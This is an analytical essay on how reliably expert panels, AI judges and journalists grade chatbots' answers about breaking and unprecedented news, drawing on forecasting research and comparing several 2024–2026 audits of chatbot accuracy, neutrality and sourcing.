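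Klein's fire commanders met both conditions. They had fought many fires, and a building about to collapse often shows signs of it, so the commanders could usually think of a workable plan without comparing alternatives. When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt sure that he understood each one, but results from the training school showed that his assessments predicted almost nothing.

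An unprecedented event seems to offer experts neither regular patterns to learn from nor a chance to practice. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters in a skyscraper whose supports have unexpectedly lost their heat shielding. A commander's sense of how long a tall building will stand comes from buildings with the shielding intact. An expert who grades a chatbot's account of a new kind of war may also wait years for feedback on the grade, or never get it.

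Goldfarb and colleagues suggest that important tasks in intelligence analysis and financial risk assessment may meet the two conditions. But Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau, which found that experienced livestock judges, astronomers and test pilots performed well, but intelligence analysts, stockbrokers and clinical psychologists performed poorly. Forum AI cites the same review to support its method, and the people it interviewed for its standards include former intelligence directors.

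Intelligence analysts can still have useful knowledge. Kahneman and Klein think most professionals are skilled at some of their tasks and not at others, which they call "fractionated expertise". For example, weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. An analyst may know a conflict in great detail and still be bad at predicting how it will end.

#### Familiar parts of a new event

Defenders of expert panels can reply that new events are rarely new in every respect. When a new virus appears, hospitals still report some deaths late, and governments may have reasons to play down the outbreak. An epidemiologist will recognize these problems and know which figures to distrust.

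Klein also considers recognizing that a situation is unfamiliar a sign of real expertise. Good doctors notice when a case fits no category they know and start looking for another explanation. An expert grader with this skill could mark down a chatbot that treated a new disease as ordinary influenza. But Kahneman and Klein agree that people are much worse at telling which of their own intuitions are sound. A mistaken intuition can feel as convincing as a correct one, so an expert may recognize that an event is unfamiliar and still trust a mistaken intuition about it.

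Another reply is that grading an answer is different from predicting an outcome. A grader doesn't need to know who will win a war to see that a chatbot has taken its casualty figures from one side. Many answers can be graded without predicting anything, but others contain forecasts, such as how soon a vaccine will be ready, and the grader has to decide whether the chatbot's confidence is justified. Experiments on forecasting are therefore relevant, though they probably make experts look worse than experiments on grading would.

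#### Software that imitates experts

Some of the research that Kahneman and Klein review supports Forum AI's decision to automate its experts' judgement. In a 1970 study by Lewis Goldberg, 29 clinicians used personality tests to decide whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg built a statistical model of how each clinician decided, then tested the clinicians and the models on new cases. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on, because they applied the same criteria every time. A calibrated AI judge might be more accurate than its experts for the same reason.

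However, Kahneman and Klein add that an algorithm needs a body of similar cases, and that changing conditions can make it obsolete. An unprecedented event raises both problems, so any doubt that novelty casts on experts also applies to software that learned from older events.

### Political experts and trained forecasters

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed about how the cold war was going. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, asks what "expert" could mean if such people disagreed so much. Tetlock then collected experts' long-term forecasts and published the results in 2005. According to Kahneman and Klein's summary, experts with extensive education and experience were no better than untrained newspaper readers at making long-term forecasts of political events.

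Kahneman and Klein attribute the experts' poor forecasts in Tetlock's study to the task, because they think large-scale history is too complex for anyone to forecast far ahead. On that view, Tetlock's result is little evidence about whether an expert can tell a good account of this morning's coup from a bad one. But it suggests that a panel should be wary of rewarding chatbots for confident claims about what the coup will lead to.

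Tetlock's later work was more encouraging. The Good Judgment Project, which he helped lead, did exceptionally well in a forecasting competition run by an American intelligence research agency. Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021) report in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* that the project members' stated probabilities closely matched how often events happened. Its leaders credited the way they had chosen and motivated the team, and found evidence that training and teamwork helped.

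Goldfarb and colleagues take this as support for giving expert judgement more structure. But Recchia and colleagues describe the project's forecasters as non-experts, meaning that they were practiced at forecasting but weren't specialists in the subject. The project's success therefore supports training ordinary people and tracking their accuracy at least as strongly as it supports structuring expert judgement.

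Which experts a company recruits may also matter. Recchia and colleagues cite a study by Tetlock and others, which found that experts who advised policymakers and gave interviews more often were also more overconfident. The cause is unclear, since journalists may seek out people who sound certain. Forum AI's network includes many public figures, so the company has reason to check for overconfidence. It says it prefers people whose work exposes their conclusions to challenge, which could help. An analysis of more than 3,500 forecasts in real intelligence reports found that analysts were underconfident, and the researchers thought pressure to answer for mistakes might be part of the reason.

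### The first months of COVID-19

Recchia and colleagues ran the most useful comparison of experts and the public during an unprecedented event. In April 2020 they asked 140 experts and 2,086 other people in the United Kingdom to forecast four figures for the end of the year. Most of the experts were statisticians or mathematical modelers, but 35 were clinicians and 19 were epidemiologists. For each figure, people gave a best guess and a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing it.

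| By the end of 2020 | Outcome | Experts' median forecast | Public's median forecast | Experts whose range contained the outcome | Members of the public whose range contained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the UK | 75,346 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 36% | 10% |
| Infections in the UK | 6.4 million | 4 million | 250,000 | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 | 50 | 42% | 10% |
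| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 40 | 57% | 20% |

The last three outcomes are later estimates, because nobody counted every infection.

The experts were overconfident, but the public was much more so. If people had judged their own uncertainty well, about three of each person's four ranges would have contained the outcome. The experts averaged 1.8, the public 0.5, and the quarter of the public with the best numerical skills 0.7.

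Pooling the public's forecasts didn't make them accurate. The median forecast for infections was too low by a factor of about 25, even though the group was very large. Most people erred in the same direction, and a bigger crowd doesn't correct that kind of error. This is better evidence for Forum AI's low opinion of crowds than most of the experiments on news articles, because it concerns an event without a close precedent.

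The researchers also combined the ranges into one forecast per group and scored each forecast for accuracy and precision. The numerate members of the public had about 1.3 times as much error as the experts on deaths and 1.1 times as much on infections. On the two fatality rates, they had 3.6 and 5.9 times as much.

Recchia and colleagues suspect that the experts did well on fatality rates because they knew of early published estimates. This fits the argument that experts know which sources to trust, but it also suggests that their biggest advantage came from information they could have shared. An epidemiologist might have removed much of the gap by giving lay raters or an AI judge a link to the best early estimate. Nobody could look up how far the virus would spread, and on that question the experts' pooled forecasts were only slightly better than those of numerate laypeople.

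The study probably doesn't show experts at their best. The researchers recruited them through social media, offered little incentive for accuracy and asked for quick answers. They also asked for a best guess before a range, which tends to make people's ranges too narrow.

#### Specialists and practiced amateurs

More specialized experts were also overconfident. In mid-March 2020, 18 infectious disease modelers forecast the number of reported American COVID-19 cases on March 29, less than two weeks later. The actual number, 139,061, was well above their combined 80% range of 10,500 to 81,500, and above the highest figure that 15 of the 18 had thought plausible. Their 80% range for American deaths by the end of the year was much wider, from 195,000 to 1.2 million, and contained the official count of 379,705.

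McAndrew and Reich (2022) ran that survey and 12 others. In *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, they note that few computer models were making public forecasts at the time. An expert's imperfect forecast range can still be useful when there is nothing better, and so could an expert's grade of an AI's answer on the first day of a crisis.

People with forecasting practice but no medical background sometimes did better than experts. According to Recchia and colleagues, users of the forecasting site Metaculus beat experts in infectious disease modeling on several COVID-19 questions. In May 2020, though, the experts came closer on American COVID-19 deaths that year, with a median forecast of 256,000 compared with 197,000 on Metaculus. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* describes two other COVID-19 studies in which groups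 of people forecast cases better than mathematical models but forecast deaths worse. The pattern was the same when the researchers counted only self-described experts.

### Social scientists during the pandemic

COVID-19 also changed how people lived and felt, which social scientists might be expected to understand. In *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023), 86 teams of scientists forecast 12 measures of American attitudes and well-being for each month from May 2020 to April 2021. The measures included life satisfaction, political polarization and bias against Asian Americans. Every team received more than three years of past data.

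The researchers compared the teams of scientists with 802 members of the public and with three simple calculations. One used the historical average, another continued a straight-line trend, and the third was a random walk, which starts from recent values and adds changes like those seen in the past. The teams beat all three calculations on only one of the 12 measures and were significantly more accurate than the public on four.

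Six months later, 120 teams made new forecasts with data from the start of the pandemic and beat all three calculations on five measures. Teams that entered both rounds had about 22% less error in the second round when forecasting the same months. Experts seem to need some data from a new event before their knowledge becomes useful, so an evaluator who collects expert grades in the first week should ask the panel to review those grades later.

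Teams with a member who had published on the topic were more accurate, but the effect was small. Teams' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy, much as Kahneman and Klein would expect. Roughly half the teams used theory or intuition without modeling the data, and in the first round these teams did no better than the public. Evaluators therefore have reason to ask panelists what evidence supports a grade and to give little weight to their confidence.

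#### Judging what has already happened

A defender of expert panels could object that graders judge what has already happened, which should be easier than forecasting. Hutcherson, Sharpinskyi and colleagues tested this in autumn 2020 by asking 270 psychological scientists and 411 other people how conditions such as loneliness, violent crime and trust had changed in the United States over the previous six months (*On the Accuracy, Media Representation, and Public Perception of Psychological Scientists’ Judgments*, 2023).

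The evidence favored the view that the scientists did no better than chance on average, as it had when other scientists tried to predict the changes that spring. Neither scientific training nor claimed expertise in the topic improved accuracy. Hindsight therefore didn't help much when people relied on general impressions. But estimating a national trend in a short survey is harder than checking an answer against the polls it cites, so the result casts more doubt on unaided judgement than on careful grading.

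Hutcherson and colleagues also examined 719 statements that psychological scientists made to the press in the first months of the pandemic. More than a quarter fell outside the speaker's area of expertise, and the scientists mostly relied on intuition and analogy. Forum AI's other product, in which experts comment on breaking news within minutes, carries the same risk, because a panelist who knows one part of a story well may feel pressure to comment on the rest.

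### Forecasts of AI progress

Subject knowledge seems to have helped more with recent surprises in AI. Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that AI experts underestimated it less than superforecasters and the public. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had already reached $100 billion by July. The leaders of AI companies made the most accurate forecasts, which were only slightly too optimistic. They have a commercial interest in optimism, but they may also have known more about what was coming.

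The AI experts still made large errors. More than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem such as a Millennium Problem. AI solved one in September 2026. Todd, who had written about AI progress for years, had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

Part of Todd's explanation is that progress had sped up in 2024 and forecasters didn't know whether the faster trend would last. Many of Todd's own forecasts were a compromise between the old trend and the new one. An expert grader could make the same mistake by assuming the first reports of an unusual event are exaggerated because similar reports have been before.

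Todd's list may make forecasters look worse than they were overall. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low on a cybersecurity benchmark but nearly exact on a difficult mathematics benchmark, where the forecast for the end of 2025 was 40% and the best score was 40.7%.

Expertise in AI also doesn't extend to all of AI's effects. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that people with excellent records on technical progress have done worse on politics and culture. Nardo's example is the essay *What 2026 Looks Like*, whose technical forecasts were mostly accurate but whose political ones mostly weren't. This looks like what Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. If a story begins with a new model's abilities and turns into a dispute over regulation, the evaluator may need a different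 panel of experts.

### Experts as checkers

An experiment on AI-written research reports comes closer to what Forum AI asks of its experts. For *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited PhD-level specialists in fields such as public health, education and control theory, all of whom had published peer-reviewed work in their area as first author. The specialists proposed six research questions, AI systems wrote a report on each, and the specialists chose the three they felt most confident checking.

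The specialists then judged whether the research literature supported individual claims. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers. Some of these tests were narrow, sound claims that the researchers had confirmed against a cited source. Most contained a realistic error that the researchers had introduced, such as a wrong citation, a reversed cause and effect, or a missing qualification. The specialists knew that they had to pass hidden tests to receive full pay, but they judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly.

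Of the 143 hidden claims, 120 contained planted errors, so someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. The specialists got 87 right and 56 wrong. They missed at least 33 of the planted errors and possibly as many as 56, or nearly half, depending on how many of the 23 sound claims they misjudged.

The score would be higher on a more typical set of claims. About 27% of the other claims in the test set were unsupported. On such a mix, a checker who accepted every sound claim and caught 53% of the errors would be right about 87% of the time. But that checker would still miss almost half the errors, and finding errors is a large part of a grader's job.

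#### Letting models challenge the experts

Huang and colleagues then tried a procedure they call audit-then-score. An AI model checks the same claims and has to give evidence and reasons wherever it disagrees with the current label. The expert compares the model's case with the reasons for the existing label and changes the label if the model's case is stronger. The researchers score the model only after this review.

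They repeated this with three increasingly capable AI checkers. The experts' accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%. The published percentages for the first round of challenges correspond to the following numbers of claims.

| Expert's first verdict | Model's verdict | Expert's final verdict | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 32 |
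| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 19 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 |

Experts accepted the model's correction in 32 of the 40 cases where they were wrong and the model was right, and they kept their own answer in 19 of the 23 cases where they were right and the model was wrong. They were clearly not just deferring to the model. Experts and model together did better than the experts alone or the model alone, which was right about 73% of the time.

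Amazon's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, an account of the project by members of the research team, suggests why. An expert working from scratch has to find the evidence, interpret it and reach a verdict, while an auditor can concentrate on comparing two specific arguments. Some of the improvement may also have come from looking at the claims again, and the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of the model's evidence.

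The result supports using experts, but in a different role from the one Forum AI usually gives them. Forum AI's specialists set the labels first, and a senior fact-checker later reviewed some of the AI judge's objections. Huang and colleagues' results suggest making such objections a regular part of labeling, before the experts' labels become the standard.

Auditors may not always need to be human experts. Huang and colleagues had AI models audit one another, and in every pairing the audited verdicts were more accurate than the reviewed model's original verdicts. Auditing can't correct a mistake that everyone makes. In 16 cases, the expert and the first model were both wrong, and none of those verdicts improved in that round.

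#### Checking claims about something new

The procedure would be harder to use on the first day of an unprecedented event, because building the benchmark took more than 400 hours of expert time for 944 claims. The three audit rounds accounted for about a third of the experts' effort on the test set, and each round took less time than the one before. An evaluator could make the procedure feasible by auditing only the most consequential claims in an answer.

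A larger problem is that the AI checkers relied on published research. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the checkers can't run experiments to settle questions on which studies are missing or conflicting. On the first day of a new epidemic there may be almost no literature, and a model that challenges an expert may cite the same thin reports the expert has already read. The 90.9% is therefore better evidence of how experts can correct oversights than of how well they can judge questions nobody can yet answer.

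The specialists were also PhD students, earlier in their careers than most of Forum AI's advisers. More experienced people might catch more errors, but checking citations takes patience and time as well, and a former Cabinet secretary may have less of both.

### What expert consensus can stand for

Goldfarb and colleagues use experts' consensus as the gold label, but they acknowledge that "expert consensus is not the same as objective truth" and that an equally qualified panel might have produced materially different labels. They plan to test this with more experts. Experts already disagree in Forum AI's own data, where two specialists reached an alpha of only 0.39 on factual claims.

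How much a consensus reveals about a fact depends on how the experts reached it. Suppose five virologists vote on whether a new disease spreads before symptoms appear. Assume that each is right 70% of the time, that their errors are independent, and that both answers were equally likely beforehand. If *m* experts vote for an answer and *n* vote against it, then

odds that the answer is right = (0.7 ÷ 0.3)^(*m* − *n*).

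A unanimous vote by five virologists has about a 99% chance of being right, while a three-to-two vote has a 70% chance, no better than asking one virologist. If an evaluator records only the majority verdict, both votes produce the same gold label.

Even the 99% depends on the experts' errors being independent. Five virologists who have read the same early study from one hospital may judge little better than one. Discussion can bring their votes closer together without adding evidence, so an evaluator should record each expert's verdict before the panel meets.

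For some judgements, such as whether an answer treats both sides of a war fairly, agreement may be the best standard available, because no later investigation will settle them. If diplomats and journalists with opposing views all call an answer fair, the evaluator learns that a wide range of informed people find it acceptable. How useful this is depends on who was on the panel. Five retired officials from one country might agree easily and still miss what a reader in another country would find one-sided.

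Experts can also agree on how much is still unknown. If the virologists split three to two, the best answer may be that specialists disagree, and a chatbot that confidently sides with the majority should lose marks. An evaluator could write "specialists disagree" into the answer key on the first day and change it once better evidence arrives. This would use the disagreement that Forum AI currently discards by assigning single labels.

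An evaluator could test a consensus by having two panels grade the same early answers independently, then comparing their factual verdicts with what investigators later establish. If the panels often disagree, the grades depend on which experts were chosen. If they agree but later prove wrong, they probably shared an assumption that the new event had made obsolete.

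## Why audits of the same chatbots reach opposite results

A chatbot's grade depends on both who the graders are and what they count. In February 2026, four of the six chatbots in the BBC-based test by Suzgun and colleagues correctly answered more than 90% of questions about same-day news. Three months later, Forum AI announced that a leading chatbot's answer to a question about the American midterm elections had a 90% chance of being flawed. Both audits tested chatbots from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI.

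Both results can be true. Suzgun and colleagues asked for one detail at a time and offered five possible answers. For NewsBench, Forum AI had the chatbots write full answers and checked each one for several kinds of fault. A chatbot may get most single details right and still make a mistake in most full answers, because each full answer has more places to go wrong.

### What NewsBench counts as a flaw

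Forum AI called an election answer flawed if it contained a factual error, leaned clearly towards one party or cited a foreign state-controlled outlet. The table gives Wilde and colleagues' results for all 3,135 prompts, not just those about elections.

| Chatbot | Answers with a false claim | Answers that failed on neutrality | Average source quality (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 8.9% | 25.2% | 74.3 |
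| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.6% | 17.0% | 78.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41.1% | 17.8% | 81.5 |
| Grok 4.3 | 42.9% | 29.9% | 73.7 |

Each of the first three chatbots ranked highest in one column. Among answers that failed on neutrality and had a clear direction, ChatGPT's leaned left about 16 times as often as right, Claude's 13 times and Gemini's 5 times. Grok's leaned right four times as often as left.

Some faults are much more serious than others. Grok said that Iran had no effective navy, air force or advanced air defenses left, when public reporting described them as degraded. That counts as one factual error, and so does a share price that is off by a few dollars. An entirely correct answer can also have a fault, as when Claude was asked what form of government the United States has and cited Global Times, a Chinese state tabloid.

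The 90% figure is hard to reconstruct. Across the whole benchmark, about 30% of answers had a factual error, 23% failed on neutrality and 15% cited state-controlled media. Even if no answer had two of these faults, the total would be under 70%, so election answers must have been much worse than the rest. Nearly 36% of them contained a factual error, according to *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, a Bloomberg story carried by The Star. To reach 90%, at least another 54% must have had a partisan lean or a state-controlled source but no factual error.

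In its launch post, Forum AI doesn't say how common either fault was in election answers. The Star quotes a looser description, in which answers failed on "accuracy, bias, or source selection". If poor source selection includes citing a bank or a retailer, as more than 45% of all answers did, a 90% failure rate is much easier to reach. But Forum AI says commercial sources are not automatically a problem.

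The Star also quotes what Forum AI called one of its sharpest findings, that the most professional-looking answers with the strongest-looking citations were the most likely to contain buried errors. Claude's answers fit this description. Grok's don't, since it had the weakest sources and the most answers with errors. Gemini came second on both measures.

### How length multiplies errors

A longer answer has more chances to go wrong. If each claim is false with probability *p*, and one false claim doesn't make another more likely, the probability that an answer with *n* claims contains at least one false claim is

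1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

The table applies this formula to NewsBench's figures.

| Chatbot | Average claims per answer | False claims | Answers with a false claim, if errors were independent | Answers with a false claim, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 13.9 | 0.85% | 11% | 9% |
| Gemini | 11.5 | 3.07% | 30% | 25% |
| Claude | 17.0 | 4.30% | 53% | 41% |
| Grok | 19.0 | 3.62% | 50% | 43% |

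By this measure, between 95.7% and 99.2% of the chatbots' claims were acceptable, which is much closer to the result of the BBC-based test. The comparison is still loose because many claims in a long answer are background that is easy to get right, whereas Suzgun and colleagues asked about details a chatbot would have to look up. NewsBench's AI judge also rejects some sound claims.

The reported figures are lower than the formula predicts because errors cluster in the same answers. Suppose two chatbots each make 40 false claims in 100 answers. If the first makes one false claim in each of 40 answers and the second makes four in each of ten, 40% of the first chatbot's answers are flawed but only 10% of the second's.

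False claims may cluster because a chatbot that relies on an outdated article can copy several wrong facts from it, and because some subjects are harder than others. Claude's flawed answers seem to have contained about 1.8 false claims each, compared with the 1.4 that independent errors would produce. Answers also vary in length, and the longest ones contain more of the errors, which further lowers the share of answers with at least one.

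Answer length even changed the chatbots' ranking. Grok's claims were false less often than Claude's, but Grok made more claims per answer, so a larger share of its answers contained an error. If Claude had made as few claims per answer as Gemini, the formula would predict errors in 40% of its answers instead of 53%.

A developer could therefore improve a chatbot's factuality score by making it say less. Shorter answers might help users who want a single figure, but they could also omit the context that makes it meaningful. Evaluators should report both the rate of false claims and the share of flawed answers, and preferably count serious errors separately.

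### Breaking news and lasting topics

NewsBench also indicates that chatbots make more mistakes on breaking news: 44% of their answers about it contained at least one factual error, compared with 26% of answers on lasting, or "evergreen", topics. These figures come from Forum AI's own report, as quoted in Statement's online newspaper article *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics*, and appear in neither the launch post nor the paper.

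The company seems to have defined breaking news more narrowly than the benchmark's current-events set, which makes up 34% of the prompts. If the breaking-news error rate applied to that set and the evergreen rate to the other 66%, the overall rate would be about 32%, but the four chatbots averaged 29%. For the average to be that low, only about a fifth of the prompts could have been breaking news, assuming every prompt was either breaking or evergreen.

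The difference between 44% and 26% is plausible, since a chatbot searching for an hour-old story will find fewer and less settled reports. If each answer has 15 claims and errors are independent, these figures correspond to false-claim rates of about 3.8% and 2.0%. But the breaking-news answers may also have been longer, or the judge may have been less reliable on them. Wilde and colleagues don't report the judge's accuracy separately for recent events. The comparison suggests that new events are harder for chatbots to describe, but it doesn't measure how much harder they are to grade.

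### One election, many error rates

Several other audits covered the 2026 midterms. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes research that the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned from Dewey Digital. The firm collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races from seven AI products, using questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported on another study in September. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) described a review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides.

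| Reported by | What counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gardner | A clear factual error, on any question | 5.1% |
| Gardner | An error on voting logistics that could mislead a voter | 5.9% |
| Gardner | A clear error or misleading claim, on any question | 10.9% |
| Gardner | An outdated or inaccurate fact about voting logistics | 13.9% |
| Nix | An incomplete or outdated answer about voting | Nearly a third |
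| The Star | At least one factual error in an election answer (NewsBench) | Nearly 36% |
| Wilkins | Basic information wrong in a voter guide | Up to 48% |
| Forum AI | A factual error, partisan lean or state-controlled source | 90% |

The first four figures come from a single audit, so its publisher could truthfully have chosen a headline figure from 5% to 14%. The 5.9% figure may be the most useful to a voter, because it covers mistakes that could make someone miss a deadline or turn up on the wrong day.

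Counting refusals in the total also makes a chatbot look more accurate, because a chatbot that declines to answer makes no factual mistakes. In the states where Dewey Digital asked voting questions in both languages, 32% of the Spanish answers and 14% of the English ones were refusals, errors or blanks. An evaluator who wants to know whether voters got help should report refusals separately.

### Why the rankings reversed

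In February, Grok 4 answered 95% of the BBC-based questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 85%. In May, NewsBench put ChatGPT well ahead on factual accuracy and Grok last. The results differ partly because OpenAI and xAI had both released newer models in the meantime. Suzgun and colleagues also acknowledge that a test built from BBC articles favors companies whose software has better access to the BBC's website.

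Both audits also used one of the tested models to run the test. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the BBC-based questions and then got the highest score on them. For this reason, Suzgun and colleagues warn readers not to make much of small score gaps between the top models. Wilde and colleagues built their factuality judge from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, and NewsBench tested GPT-5.5 as ChatGPT. A judge may accept a mistake that it would have made itself.

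That may not have happened, and the midterm audit gives some reason to believe NewsBench's ranking. In that audit, Claude gave wrong or outdated information on one in three voting questions, and ChatGPT did so on one in ten. Forum AI could test the possibility by having another company's model check a sample of the same claims.

### Audits by journalists and election officials

Several other audits used human graders, and their results also range from alarming to reassuring. So the choice between human and automated grading can't explain the disagreement by itself.

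#### The European broadcasters

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran the study *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) with the BBC. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Each broadcaster graded all four assistants on the same 30 core questions, for a total of 2,640 answers, and some added questions about local news.

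The journalists found that 45% of more than 3,000 answers had a significant issue, which *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) defines as something that could materially mislead the user. An answer could fail because it contained a factual error, left out important context, presented opinion as fact or cited a source that didn't support the claim. The German broadcaster DW found significant issues in 53% of its answers but accuracy problems in only 29%, so at least 24% had a significant issue without an accuracy problem. NewsBench's factuality check doesn't penalize omissions, so a very short answer could pass it but fail the broadcasters' test.

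Some errors needed no special knowledge to spot. ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope after he had died, although the source it cited had the correct information. Others were much easier for a local journalist to catch. Perplexity said that surrogacy was banned in the Czech Republic, where the law neither permits nor prohibits it. A rater elsewhere might have accepted the chatbot's answer after finding a page that supported it.

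Gemini did by far the worst, with significant issues in 76% of its answers (Tech Brew, 2025). A year later, it was the only chatbot in the top two on all three of NewsBench's main measures. The newer model may be much better, but the tests also differed, so we can't tell how much of the change was real progress. A smaller BBC study in February 2025 had found significant issues in 51% of answers across all assistants. The later figure of 45% is weak evidence of improvement, because many more broadcasters took part in the later study.

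#### False stories spread by governments

In August 2026 the American broadcaster NPR published a more favorable result, from an experiment with NewsGuard, in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*. The researchers chose 15 false narratives that China, Iran, Russia or their allies had spread. They asked six chatbots two questions about each narrative, one neutral and one that assumed it was true. The chatbots rebutted the false narrative about three-quarters of the time.

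NPR's journalists compared the 180 answers with NewsGuard's fact checks. To pass, an answer had to open with a correct reply or a challenge to the false premise, analyze the claim or its sources accurately, and reach the right conclusion. One answer from Meta AI failed because it presented a fake magazine report about Ukrainian soldiers as real and included doubts only in the sixth paragraph. But NPR checked only the central facts, so an answer that correctly stated that Russia had shelled a monastery but gave the wrong year for the building could pass NPR's test and fail NewsBench's.

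There was also time for corrections to appear online before the researchers tested the chatbots. The false stories first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, and the researchers collected the answers in mid-July. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* explains that repeating an audit weeks later can give different results because chatbots begin to cite newly published fact checks. The same chatbots might have done worse if the researchers had tested them on the day each story appeared.

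NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search engines. The chatbots left the false stories unchallenged less often than the search results did, while the AI summaries at the top of search pages did so more often. This comparison is useful because a user who gives up on chatbots will probably go back to a search engine.

#### The same questions every day

*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, an October 2026 report by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, tested how chatbots' answers change over time by asking the same questions daily for ten weeks. Full Fact staff marked the answers to 22 questions by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. The subjects ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

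Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the main falsehoods about the more sensitive questions. But some answers presented old information as current, and several models described rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. A test that asks each question once would miss the inconsistency in the title. If a chatbot is right on six days out of seven, a one-day audit has a one-in-seven chance of recording a failure and will otherwise record a success.

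Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* mentions a trial from earlier in the year with harsher results, in which chatbots made dozens of major errors when assessing false claims. Full Fact's staff produced both sets of results, so the questions probably explain much of the difference. The trial used claims that were already misleading people, while the benchmark included settled rules on official websites.

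#### An early test by election officials

The AI Democracy Projects carried out a similar exercise in January 2024, when chatbots were much weaker. *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (Angwin, Nelson and Palta, 2024) describes a workshop where more than 40 election officials and other experts asked five models 26 questions and rated the 130 answers. The headline figure was 51%, the share of answers that a majority of raters judged inaccurate. It would have been 63% if the organizers had counted every answer that at least one rater judged inaccurate.

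Inaccurate answers tended to be longer, as we would expect if each statement in an answer has an independent chance of being wrong. All five models gave inaccurate instructions, four to six steps long, for registering to vote in Nevada, and four didn't mention that voters could register on election day. The models are now obsolete, so these results are weak evidence about current chatbots.

#### The audits compared

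| Audit | Who graded | What they graded | Time since the event | Answers | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suzgun and colleagues, February 2026 | Software | One multiple-choice detail | Usually under a day | 12,600 | Four of six chatbots over 90% correct |
| Forum AI, May 2026 | AI judges calibrated to experts | Facts, neutrality and sources in full answers | Breaking news to lasting topics | 12,542 | 90% of election answers flawed |
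| EBU and BBC, 2025 | Journalists | Accuracy, context, opinion and sources | Often weeks or months | Over 3,000 | 45% with a significant issue |
| NPR and NewsGuard, August 2026 | Journalists | Whether the answer rebutted a false story | Up to about seven months | 180 | About three-quarters rebutted it |
| Full Fact, October 2026 | Fact-checkers | Five criteria, including consistency | Mostly standing rules and facts | 22 questions, asked daily | Mixed |
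| Angwin and colleagues, 2024 | Election officials and other experts | Accuracy, bias, completeness and harm | Mostly standing election rules | 130 | 51% inaccurate |

### Time and scale

Software grades answers far faster than people do. Suzgun and colleagues graded 900 answers a day. According to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), Forum AI announced results on May 20 for the model versions available on May 10. The European journalists graded answers in June and July 2025, and the EBU published the study in late October.

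Forum AI uses experts to calibrate its judges instead of having them grade everything because there are too many claims to check. At about 15 claims per answer, the 12,542 answers in NewsBench contained around 190,000 claims. If a fact-checker needed five minutes for each, checking them all would take about 16,000 hours, or eight years of full-time work. The European study was able to use people because it had far fewer answers and divided them among 22 organizations.

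Full Fact tested five models, according to Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds*. If it asked each model all 22 questions every day for ten weeks, it collected about 7,700 answers. Repeating the same questions makes manual grading easier, because the team can research each benchmark answer once and update it when the facts change. The method works better for voter ID rules than for a missile strike, where new questions arise every day.

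People can study a small sample closely, while software can cover a crisis as it unfolds. An evaluator could combine them by having software grade every answer and journalists recheck a random sample within a day or two, including answers the software passed.

### Who pays, and who can check

Auditors other than Forum AI also have an interest in the results. Chatbots reuse the broadcasters' news, and the broadcasters' toolkit mentions protecting media organizations' brands. Most of the BBC-based test's researchers work at Stanford, but two are also affiliated with the AI company Together AI. Innovating for the Public Good included questions based on attacks against Democratic candidates, which could affect its comparison of the parties.

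An auditor's interest in the outcome is less worrying when the result goes against it. NewsGuard's business is tracking online falsehoods, so one might expect it to emphasize the danger of chatbots, yet its experiment with NPR found that the chatbots mostly resisted false stories. Whether outsiders can check the work matters more than the auditor's motives. Suzgun and colleagues released their code, data and results, Angwin and colleagues published every question, answer and rating, and Full Fact's report includes its questions and benchmark answers. Forum AI's prompts are private, so outsiders can't examine most of the 90%.

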